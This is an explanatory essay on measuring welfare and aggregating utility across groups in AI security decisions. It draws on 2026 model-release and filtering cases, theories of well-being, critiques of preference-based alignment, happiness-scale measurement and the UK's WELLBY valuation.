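# Measuring utility and aggregating welfare across groups with different preferences in AI security decisions

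## AI security decisions and the groups they affect

An AI security decision is a choice about how much protection to provide against harm from AI systems, what burdens to impose in doing so, and who should bear them. A company makes one when it decides who may use a model that can break into computers, or how readily a safeguard should block a customer's request. A government makes one when it orders a model off the market. The harm may come from criminals who use the model, from thieves who copy it, or from the model's own unwanted behaviour. Protecting against any of these imposes burdens, often on people other than those it makes safer.

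Choosing the best option overall therefore requires measuring what each person stands to gain or lose, comparing those measurements between people, and combining them into one verdict. Economists and philosophers have argued about how to do this since Jeremy Bentham's time. Most of their results, and their disagreements, also apply to AI security with little change.

### Who gained and who lost in 2026

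Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made several such decisions in 2026 and explained most of them publicly. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break into systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

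The partners gained a head start, which also helped many people who never used the model, because a repaired browser protects everyone who uses it. Ordinary customers went without a model that was also the best at programming in the company's own tests. Defenders who were not partners lost more, because their systems also contained flaws and they had no comparable way to look for them. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made this complaint in late April. According to The Next Web, it said that European banks without Mythos could not realistically test themselves against an adversary who had it.

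Foreign groups fared differently. British banks were due to get access early, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), which appeared nine days after the announcement. Members of the European Parliament were furious. Sandro Gozi, a French member, told The Parliament Magazine that Europe could not leave the protection of its weak points to private companies or to decisions made elsewhere. The think tank CEPA partly blamed Europe, arguing that Britain had set up a public institute to test models hands-on, while the European Union's regulation gave companies a reason to hold back.

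Another think tank, CEPS (2026), raised the difficult question of "who counts as a defender". A head start for defenders does little for a small hospital if only the largest technology firms get one. Anthropic partly addressed this on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Yet about 200 organisations had such tools, and Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them.

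A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic changed course and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with a misuse filter, which blocks or reroutes requests that look likely to help someone cause harm. When the filter flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the filter sometimes caught harmless requests. Vetted partners could use the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filter.

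Most users gained a great deal from this and lost almost nothing, but a 5% average can hide heavy losses for a few. Biologists found that nearly all their questions went to the weaker model. Anthropic had expected their frustration and accepted it, reasoning that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. AI researchers objected to a different set of limits, which applied to building advanced language models and were not visible to users. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and the company agreed to show users when those limits applied.

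On 12 June the US government barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a trick for getting round the filter. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the trick had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that this was a poor reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

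If the trick had really opened the model to attackers, the shutdown would have protected people in Europe and Asia, among others. Instead, it mostly harmed them, and they had no vote in the government that imposed it. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, concluded that Europe can suddenly lose access to advanced AI. The episode also raises the question of whose welfare to count, which any calculation of overall welfare has to settle first. An official who counts only Americans may reach the opposite verdict from one who counts everyone, even if they agree on the facts.

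In the last case, the decision was to be more cautious. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted his explanation that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also delayed training the next model from November to January. He did this to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values.

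Neither step took an existing model away from anyone. Customers had to wait longer for an improvement, while people who might have been attacked with the help of a badly filtered model were spared that risk. Those people could be anywhere, since an attacker can reach a clinic in Manila as easily as one in Ohio. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts medicine and the reduction of poverty among the things AI will improve. If he is right, a delay postpones some of those benefits for people who have never heard of his company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, although shareholders might have expected a loss because Amodei himself called such delays costly. One morning's trading is weak evidence of who will eventually lose from the delay.

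The people who wanted more caution also disagreed about how much. Nolan also reported that earlier in November, more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic's answer on that point was a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for such work.

### From consequences to welfare

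Anthropic defended its biology filter by weighing the frustration of many honest users against a small chance of something terrible. A 2018 book chapter on ethics and AI security argued that this way of thinking suits the subject, because problems of AI security give reasons to favour consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences) over deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm). Part of the argument rests on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can save several people from a runaway trolley only if one other person dies.

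Deontologists can still draw a moral distinction between breaking into a hospital's computers and failing to sell the hospital a tool that would have prevented the break-in. But decisions about release are hard to make without weighing consequences. Every option leaves someone worse off than they would be under another option, so a rule against leaving anyone worse off would forbid them all. Most deontologists also grant that consequences matter to some extent, so they still need to know how large those consequences are.

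The consequences also have to be consequences for people. By June the organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws. That count doesn't measure how much people benefited, because a flaw that nobody would ever have exploited harms no one, and finding a flaw protects no one until it is repaired. The consequences that matter are changes in welfare, the usual word for how well a person's life goes for that person.

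Utility is a number that represents a person's welfare or preferences. Welfare and preferences can differ, because people sometimes want things that do them no good. An option is a policy the decision-maker can choose, and a social welfare function is a rule that ranks the options using information about everyone's utility.

The best-known rule of this kind is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's utility and ranks the option with the highest total first. That option can impose a heavy loss on a few people if the others gain enough in total. Under maximin, the best option is the one whose worst-off person is best off, regardless of how everyone else fares. Applying the utilitarian sum to the biology filter requires estimating how much research the filter slows down and weighing that against the reduced chance of a catastrophe. Applying maximin requires identifying the person who would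 fare worst under each policy, who could be the victim of an engineered virus or a patient who dies waiting for a drug. Two people could agree on every fact about the filter and still disagree about whether Anthropic should have shipped it because they follow different rules.

Followers of either rule can accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better. Hardly anyone objects to this when people know what they are choosing, but the principle offers no guidance when people disagree.

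### A running example

Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and has to choose among three ways to release it. Under open release, anyone may use the model without a misuse filter. Under filtered release, anyone may use it, but only with the filter. Under restricted access, only vetted organisations may use it, and they get it without the filter.

The decision affects three groups of equal size: ordinary users, people exposed to attacks (such as hospital patients), and the vetted organisations. Since welfare belongs to people, the last group consists of the organisations' workers and owners. The groups rank the options as follows.

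| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
| People exposed to attacks | Filtered release | Restricted access | Open release |
| Vetted organisations | Restricted access | Open release | Filtered release |

Ordinary users want the model for programming, study and office work. Open release allows all of these uses, a filter sometimes interferes with them, and restricted access prevents them.

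Open release is the most dangerous option for a hospital patient because it gives attackers the full tool. Restricted access keeps the tool from attackers and lets large software makers fix their products, but the hospital's small computer department does not get access. Filtered release is best for the patient because the hospital's staff can use the model to find weak points, while the filter stops attackers from exploiting them. This ranking depends on how the filter works. The filter on Fable 5 at launch was so broad that the new model would have given local defenders little help with security work. The later filter that Anthropic describes in *Made with Fable 5.1* fits the example better because it lets users find flaws but not develop exploits for them.

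The vetted organisations rank filtered release last because they do security work for a living and the filter blocks much of it. Open release and restricted access both give them the whole model, but they prefer restricted access because attackers do not get the model at the same time.

The example makes three important simplifications. It treats the groups as separate, but most people belong to more than one, and a patient may well be an ordinary user too. It also makes the groups equal in size so that none wins by headcount alone, whereas real groups differ greatly in size. Finally, it leaves out mixtures of the options. A real developer can mix them, as Anthropic did in June when it gave the public a filtered model and its partners an unfiltered one. Such a mixture might please both the vetted organisations and the patients, but it would not please everyone, because ordinary users and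 unvetted security workers would still have the filter.

When only the three options are available, each is some group's first choice and another group's last, and no two groups agree on which is worst. For every pair of options, at least two groups disagree about which is better, so the Pareto principle cannot rank any pair.

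## What utility can mean: happiness, satisfied preferences or a person's interests

In the running example, open release ranks first for ordinary users because they want it, but filtered release ranks first for patients because it protects them. Anyone adding up utilities has to choose between measuring what people want and measuring what is good for them, because the two can favour different options.

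Philosophers mostly sort theories of welfare into three kinds, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* attributes to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism, the happiness account, defines a person's welfare as the balance of pleasure over pain across their life. Jeremy Bentham weighted each experience by its intensity and duration, so an hour of mild worry might count as much as a minute of terror.

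On the preference account, welfare is the degree to which a person's desires come true. The world has to turn out as the person wanted, but the person need not feel satisfied or even hear about it. On the objective list account, certain things make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include health, liberty, knowledge and friendship. This account comes closest to the everyday idea of a person's interests. (Some philosophers would extend these accounts to AI systems, a question for later.)

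### Arguments for and against each account

The case for treating utility as happiness is that it is hard to see how anything could be good for someone who never enjoys it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine could give someone any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as writing a great novel, and they would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them.

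Hedonists can reply that this intuition is unreliable. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they care about the activity itself than when they pursue the pleasure, so even someone who wants only pleasure benefits from believing that activities matter in their own right. That reply has some force, but security has cases that resemble the machine. If thieves copy a hospital's records and never use them, and the hospital hides the theft, no patient feels any different, so a hedonist has to conclude that no patient has lost anything.

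The preference account easily explains both cases, because the would-be novelist wanted to write a novel and hasn't, and the patients wanted their records to stay private. It also lets people judge what matters in their own lives. Economists adopted it for the more practical reason that they could observe people's choices, including choices between gambles, and use them to build a utility function for each person. They couldn't observe pleasure directly, though surveys try to measure it.

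People can want what is bad for them, so satisfying their preferences doesn't always make them better off. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Staying satisfies his preference, but his life might have gone better outside. People also have preferences about other people's lives. Someone who hopes a stranger will recover from an illness isn't obviously better off when the stranger recovers, especially if they never find out.

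On the preference account, writing a great novel is good for someone because they want to do it. Defenders of an objective list think this reverses the explanation, since people want to write a great novel because they think it worth writing. Critics usually object that such lists are paternalistic, because whoever writes the list claims to know what is good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. Defenders can weaken this objection by putting autonomy, the freedom to run one's own life, on the list, or by counting an item only when the person also wants or enjoys it.

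Some defenders instead separate welfare from policy, since a person can believe that knowledge is good for everyone and still oppose forcing anyone to learn. This defence helps little with AI security decisions, where the purpose of measuring welfare is to choose a policy that will bind people.

### Four cases where the accounts disagree

The cases below are hypothetical. Each entry gives what the account would count in that person's welfare.

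| Case | Happiness | Satisfied preferences | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dislikes a misuse filter and does not know that it protects her clinic from attack | Her irritation counts against the filter; the distress it spares her counts for it | Her dislike counts against the filter; her wish for a working clinic counts for it | The protection of her health counts for the filter; a small loss of liberty counts against it |
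| A man has grown used to surveillance and no longer minds it | No loss | No loss, if only his present wishes count | A loss of liberty and privacy |
| A woman lives in fear of an attack that never comes | Her fear counts in full | Her wish to escape attack comes true; her wish to stop worrying does not | Little loss, unless fear damages her health or the list includes peace of mind |
| A citizen wants a developer to deny strangers access to a model | Only the pleasure he feels counts | A gain to him, even if he never learns the result | No gain to him |

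The user with the filter has two relevant preferences and doesn't know that they conflict. If surveyors ask only whether she likes the filter, they will record her dislike and miss her wish about the clinic.

The man under surveillance may have an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum emphasized this problem. On both the happiness account and the simple preference account, surveillance does less harm the longer it lasts, because people stop minding. The list avoids that result, but using it may be unfair to the man. He may prefer the cameras because he weighed crime against privacy, not because he adapted to them.

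Suppose a government can spend money either on repairing the systems at the frightened woman's hospital or on a campaign that falsely convinces her that it has repaired them. As long as no attack comes, both policies relieve her fear equally, and a hedonist has no reason to prefer the repair for her sake. If she wants the systems to be secure, and not just to feel that they are, only the repair satisfies her preference. If knowledge is on the list of things that are good for her, the deception is also a reason against the campaign.

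Some people do have wishes like the citizen's. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. Some wanted it to refuse other people, and one wrote "Don't help terrorists". About 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will do. Of these, 65% wanted guardrails and 23% rejected them.

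The answers averaged 40 words, so they probably reflect what came to mind first rather than a considered view. It is also hard to tell from them whether a respondent fears for his own safety or simply wants strangers to go without. The simple preference account counts both, although only the fear concerns the respondent's own life.

### Correcting people's preferences

Defenders of the preference account usually respond by correcting preferences before counting them. An informed preference is one a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The economist John Harsanyi argued that policy should rest on informed preferences instead of actual ones. Defenders may also launder preferences, which means discarding some of them, such as spiteful ones or all those about other people's lives.

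*Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, gives a reason to exclude even kind wishes for others from utility. Suppose a repair to a hospital's software is worth 10 units to one patient. Ten strangers who will never learn the outcome each want her to have it, with a strength of 2 units. Adding up preferences gives 30 units, yet only the patient's life has changed. This method would give more weight to patients whom many people care about than to lonely ones. If the strangers do learn of the repair and feel glad, however, their gladness is a gain of their own.

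The reply's conclusion that utility should mean happiness doesn't quite follow, because one could instead count only people's preferences about their own lives. But those are hard to separate from their other preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a parent's preferences partly consist of concern for their child. A rule that excluded this concern would give a strange picture of how the parent's life is going.

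More information doesn't always help either. The user who dislikes the filter might accept it once she learns about her clinic. But some of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents had mixed feelings about guardrails because a model had wrongly flagged harmless requests, including their own fiction, and more facts might not change their minds.

The man under surveillance may already know everything about the cameras. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when a preference has adapted to an oppressive setting, the new preference is no better informed than the old one. Information therefore gives no reason to count one preference and ignore the other.

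Someone also has to decide what an informed person would want, and for a misuse filter that is usually the developer. Users can't easily check the developer's answer, because publishing every attack the filter stops would help attackers. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer. When Anthropic used hidden limits on building language models, the people who objected were AI researchers, who were already well informed about such models.

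A more basic difficulty is that an informed preference may not be one the person has. Suppose the young monk would want to be a gardener if he knew what the life was like, but does not want it now. Sending him to the garden then satisfies none of his desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that still calls this a benefit is an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to decide what goes on the list. If so, informed-preference theories are open to the same charge of paternalism as other objective list theories.

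The rankings in the running example can still reasonably be read as informed preferences about one's own life. On this reading, ordinary users rank open release first, even though they know what the filter prevents, because they consider only their own use of the model. The example assumes this, but a real developer would need evidence for it.

### Preferences as a target for AI alignment

The same dispute also arises in research on AI alignment. Developers commonly train a model by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding it for producing the kind of answer they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for the wider view that preferences adequately represent human values and that the goal is to satisfy those preferences.

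They first object that a preference only orders options and gives no reasons for the order. A nurse may prefer filtered release because it protects patients, while a careless software company prefers it because outsiders will find fewer of its flaws. Their rankings match today, but if the developer changes the filter so that researchers can look for flaws again, the nurse may be pleased and the company dismayed. No one could have predicted this from the original rankings alone.

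A utility function can also force a ranking where a person has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think that neither option is better and also that the two are not equally good. But a utility function assigns each option a number, so it must rank one higher or rank them equally.

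People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. This is evidence of what users would enjoy, but not that the model should write such stories, since the users were not considering the copyright holders.

Preferences change, and AI systems can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if AI systems are judged only by how well they satisfy expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency can score no better than one that shapes what they want.

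Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about values, not as the target of alignment. They would have the people affected by each AI system negotiate norms suited to its role, then align the system with those norms. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence rather than the final standard, and examines which principles should govern people who disagree.

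The practice these critics attack is common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values. They found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how much the whole field relies on preferences.

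The main reply to the critics is that if people's preferences are not the standard, someone has to write one, which gives officials and developers more discretion. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard that would settle much in advance. They would train models for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would override majority preferences that conflict with those limits. They argue that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. They also argue that training on "aggregate preference" in practice means following whichever people the developer paid to rate answers, and that an explicit standard is easier to challenge.

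Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that both approaches leave room for discretion. They used the language model GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers from two datasets of human choices, judging which answer was better under each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20% of pairs, so anyone applying them would have had to decide which mattered more.

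When at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the alternative, the human raters still chose the alternative 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The raters were not necessarily careless, because they had not been working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

A developer's discretion may also reach beyond what the model does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which an AI system settles on a weighted average of the user's values, V, and fixed values that the developer chose, C. The system then pulls the user's values towards the developer's with a force of

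α × w / (λ + w) × (C − V),

where α is the system's influence on the user, w is the weight on the developer's values and λ is the weight on the user's own. If the two weights are equal, the force is half of α × (C − V). Every user feels a pull towards the same point, however different their starting values. The equation doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. If it is large, a later survey of preferences would partly measure the developer's earlier choices.

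One possible answer is to draw the principles from the public. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that builds a model's written principles from the reasons and values people give in their own words. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred these principles to those an earlier method produced. This is encouraging, although the test itself measured people's preferences.

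Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, which also requires someone to set the weights. They suggest that where people cannot reach an actual agreement, the norms should be those people would hypothetically agree to. But someone has to work out what those norms are, much as a developer has to guess what informed users would want from a filter.

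## Measuring happiness with survey answers

A developer or a government can ask people how their lives are going instead of guessing what informed people would want. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked four such questions since April 2011, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday, and how anxious they felt yesterday. People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Life satisfaction is now one of seven headline measures of national wellbeing that the ONS updates every quarter.

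Life satisfaction is a judgement about a whole life, so it suits lasting changes such as unemployment or aircraft noise. Questions about how people felt yesterday suit passing events, such as a trip to the cinema. The answers can differ, as when a programmer whose project is failing this week reports a good life but a miserable yesterday. A hedonist would care more about yesterday's feelings, because a life-satisfaction score also reflects whether people think they are achieving their goals.

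Researchers usually average the answers and compare the averages between groups. This works only if the steps between answers are equal, so that moving from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving from 7 to 8. Different people must also use the scale in the same way, so that a patient's 7 and a software engineer's 7 stand for the same level of satisfaction. Averaging treats the answers as what economists call cardinal numbers, where the size of the differences is meaningful, rather than ordinal numbers, where only the order is.

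### How relabelling can reverse a ranking

Suppose a survey asks the members of two groups whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 1.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the usual scores of 0, 1 and 2, group B has the higher average. But being pretty happy may be much closer to being very happy than to being not too happy, in which case 0, 1.5 and 2 would be better scores. Group A's average then rises to 1.5, while B's stays at 1.2 because nobody in B gave the middle answer. The same answers now put A ahead, as they do whenever the middle answer is worth more than 1.2.

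A and B could also be the same population under two policies. An open release might delight 60% of people and expose the other 40% to attacks, while a strict filter might leave everyone fairly content. Which policy is better would then depend on the value of the middle answer, which the survey did not measure.

Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that almost every comparison of average happiness has this problem, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Relabelling the three answers can reverse the ranking of two groups' averages unless the same group has the larger share of people above every cut in the scale. Everyone in A is at least pretty happy, compared with 60% of B, so A is ahead at the lower cut. B is ahead at the upper cut, because 60% of its members are very happy and none of A's are. Some relabelling will therefore reverse their averages.

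Even if one group has a larger share of people above every cutoff on the answer scale, that may not be enough to show it is happier, because each answer covers a range of feeling. Two people who both say "pretty happy" may differ a lot in how happy they are, and the survey doesn't record the difference.

Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Bond and Lang showed that the ranking is then secure only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose A's curve has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2. A leads. Now relabel each level of happiness h as e^h, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an average of

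e^(μ + σ²/2).

That is e^5.5, or about 245, for A and e^6.8, or about 898, for B. B now leads because more of its members are extremely happy. If the group that led originally had the wider spread instead, stretching the bottom of the scale far enough would reverse the ranking.

An empirical companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, re-tested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

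Comparing medians avoids the relabelling problem, because relabelling doesn't change who is in the middle of a group. The median member of A is pretty happy and the median member of B is very happy, so B has the higher median whatever the labels. But B's median would stay the same however badly the unhappy 40% fared. The median is therefore a poor guide to security decisions, where the heaviest losses often fall on a minority. It also doesn't measure total happiness, which a utilitarian needs.

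### How extreme the relabelling has to be

One reply is that Bond and Lang set too high a standard. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that survey answers may be close enough to cardinal without being exactly cardinal, so the useful question is how close they are.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares survey answers with what people did next. It uses about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount. Those who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

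This is good evidence that people don't choose their numbers at random. It is less direct evidence that each step on the scale represents an equal change in happiness, because the chance of leaving might not rise in proportion to unhappiness. For example, someone may put up with a bad job until it becomes unbearable and then quit. Kaiser also told Oxford Sparks that the team did not know whether the results would hold in poorer countries, and suggested checking whether the pattern differed by gender or age.

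Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how far a relabelling has to depart from equal steps before it overturns a result. They measure the departure with an index, C:

C = √(variance of the gaps between labels ÷ the largest variance those gaps could have).

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap spans the whole scale. In the example, the labels 0, 1.5 and 2 have gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. The largest possible variance is 1, when one gap is 2 and the other is 0, so C is √0.25, or 0.5. The ranking already reverses once the middle label passes 1.2, where C is 0.2.

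To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur ran four tests on a British sample of 1,268 people. In one, they told half the sample to treat the steps on a life-satisfaction scale as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. In two others, people rated how tall or heavy they were from 0 to 10 and later reported their actual height and weight. In the last, people moved sliders to show how they understood the gaps between steps, and 42% indicated equal steps. The estimates of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The stretching was mild in all four tests, although where it occurred on the scale varied.

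Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call values below 0.15 plausible and values above 0.30 unlikely. By that standard, B's lead in the example holds under every plausible relabelling, but some relabellings in the uncertain range between the two thresholds would remove it. However, the thresholds come from scales with eleven answers, and people may use a three-answer scale differently.

They then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers, which contained 28,522 estimates of effects on wellbeing. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates, but a plausible one could reverse only 18%. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. They also asked people to place themselves more finely within their chosen answer, which barely changed the estimates. This partly addresses Bond and Lang's point about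 the range inside each answer.

The relative size of effects was much less stable. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the harm of unemployment with the benefit of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of household income. The average ratio of the harm to the benefit ranged from about zero to ten under plausible relabellings.

Survey answers therefore show fairly well whether something makes life better or worse, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters compared with something else. Security decisions mostly depend on that comparison. Most people agree that an attack on a hospital hurts its patients and that a clumsy filter annoys its users, but they disagree about how much annoyance the protection is worth.

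### When people use the scale differently

Even if the steps on the scale are equal for each person, different people may use the scale differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to correct for this with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. For instance, a survey could show everyone the same grey circle and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. If one person says 70 and another says 50, the difference must come from how they see the circle or how they use the scale.

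From several such answers the researchers estimate two numbers for each person. The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, describes them as a "shifter", for where the person centres the scale, and a "stretcher", for how widely they spread their answers. In a simplified version,

answer = shifter + stretcher × underlying satisfaction.

If two people's satisfaction rises by 2 points, the one with a stretcher of 1 reports a rise of 2, and the one with a stretcher of 0.5 reports a rise of 1. A constant shifter cancels out when researchers survey the same people before and after a policy, but the stretcher remains. A group that avoids extreme answers will therefore seem to gain or lose less than it really does.

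In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how people used response scales, and these differences correlated with demographic characteristics. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few favourite numbers on the scale. Education and, to a lesser extent, income predicted who did this, and the habit led earlier studies to underestimate the benefit of extra income. Comparisons between software engineers and hospital patients could easily mislead for the same reason, because the two groups probably differ in both education and income.

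Kaiser and another wellbeing researcher, Alberto Prati, reviewed the calibration method for The Unjournal in November 2025. Both praised it highly, though Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples. A revised version of the paper is forthcoming. The method also assumes that people use numbers the same way when rating their own lives as when rating circles or the other items in the calibration questions.

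### The wellbeing-adjusted life year

HM Treasury converts life satisfaction into money using the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. A policy that raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years produces 1,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs. At the recommended value of £13,000 each, in 2019 prices, they are worth £5.2 million before discounting for delay.

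The £13,000 is the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is based on the Treasury's existing value for a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. Officials assumed that a healthy person scores about 8 and that a score of 1 is as bad as being dead, so a healthy year is worth 7 points and each point is worth about £10,000. The higher figure comes from a study of how income affects life satisfaction. Officials divided average earnings of £30,673 by the estimated effect, 1.96, to get roughly £16,000.

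Both figures are uncertain. One small British study put the point at which life is as bad as death at about 2, which would raise the lower figure to about £11,700. The higher figure depends on the size of the income effect, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates of this kind are sensitive to relabelling. HM Treasury acknowledges that such studies assume that the steps on the scale are equal and that a point is worth the same to everybody. It also applies one price to rich and poor for reasons of fairness.

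HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's main guide to assessing policies, still defines the unit and takes its value from the 2021 guidance. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update that guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no update, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

### What WELLBYs would count in a security decision

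The method works best for harm that has already happened. Anglian Water, a British water company, commissioned a study that matched ONS survey answers to records of floods. Sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point, which the study assumed lasted six months. Researchers could compare patients whose hospital had lost the use of its computers in an attack with patients elsewhere. If they found a loss of 0.1 points for six months among 100,000 people, the total loss would be 5,000 WELLBYs, valued at £65 million. They would have to choose the comparison carefully, because a badly run hospital may be both easier to attack and worse for its patients. The Green Book also counts only UK residents, so a British appraisal would leave out patients abroad.

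Small changes in risk are harder to value. HM Treasury warns in its guidance that a "marginal and probabilistic" benefit, such as a slight improvement in road safety, is unlikely to affect survey answers. If a misuse filter cut the yearly chance of the hospital attack from 2% to 1%, nobody's life satisfaction would noticeably change. Analysts could still multiply the 1-percentage-point fall in risk by the 5,000 WELLBYs at stake, which gives 50 WELLBYs a year, or £650,000. They would need security experts to estimate the probabilities, because the survey measures only the size of the loss.

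For an unprecedented catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, analysts would have to guess the loss as well. According to the Green Book, wellbeing values rest on past experience, "not predictions". The Green Book also warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare, extreme outcomes, and that officials can't always put a meaningful figure on a contribution to national security, including cyber security.

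Surveys may not detect the benefit of a filter that stops an attack, because the patients it protected report the same satisfaction as if nobody had planned one. But a user whose harmless request it blocked yesterday may report a worse day. A survey of momentary feelings before and after the filter's launch could therefore detect its burden and miss its protection. A life-satisfaction survey would probably miss both, since one blocked request is a small part of anyone's life. Comparing people with and without the filter would help, but if a developer launches it worldwide, there is no one without it.

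Fear of an attack is easier to record, because people can say how anxious they felt yesterday whether or not the attack ever comes. It is harder to tell how much of that anxiety a policy caused or relieved, especially when news of a dangerous model reaches everyone at once. HM Treasury's guidance gives no standard way to convert answers about anxiety into money. Its £13,000 figure applies to life satisfaction, which may barely change if the fear passes quickly.

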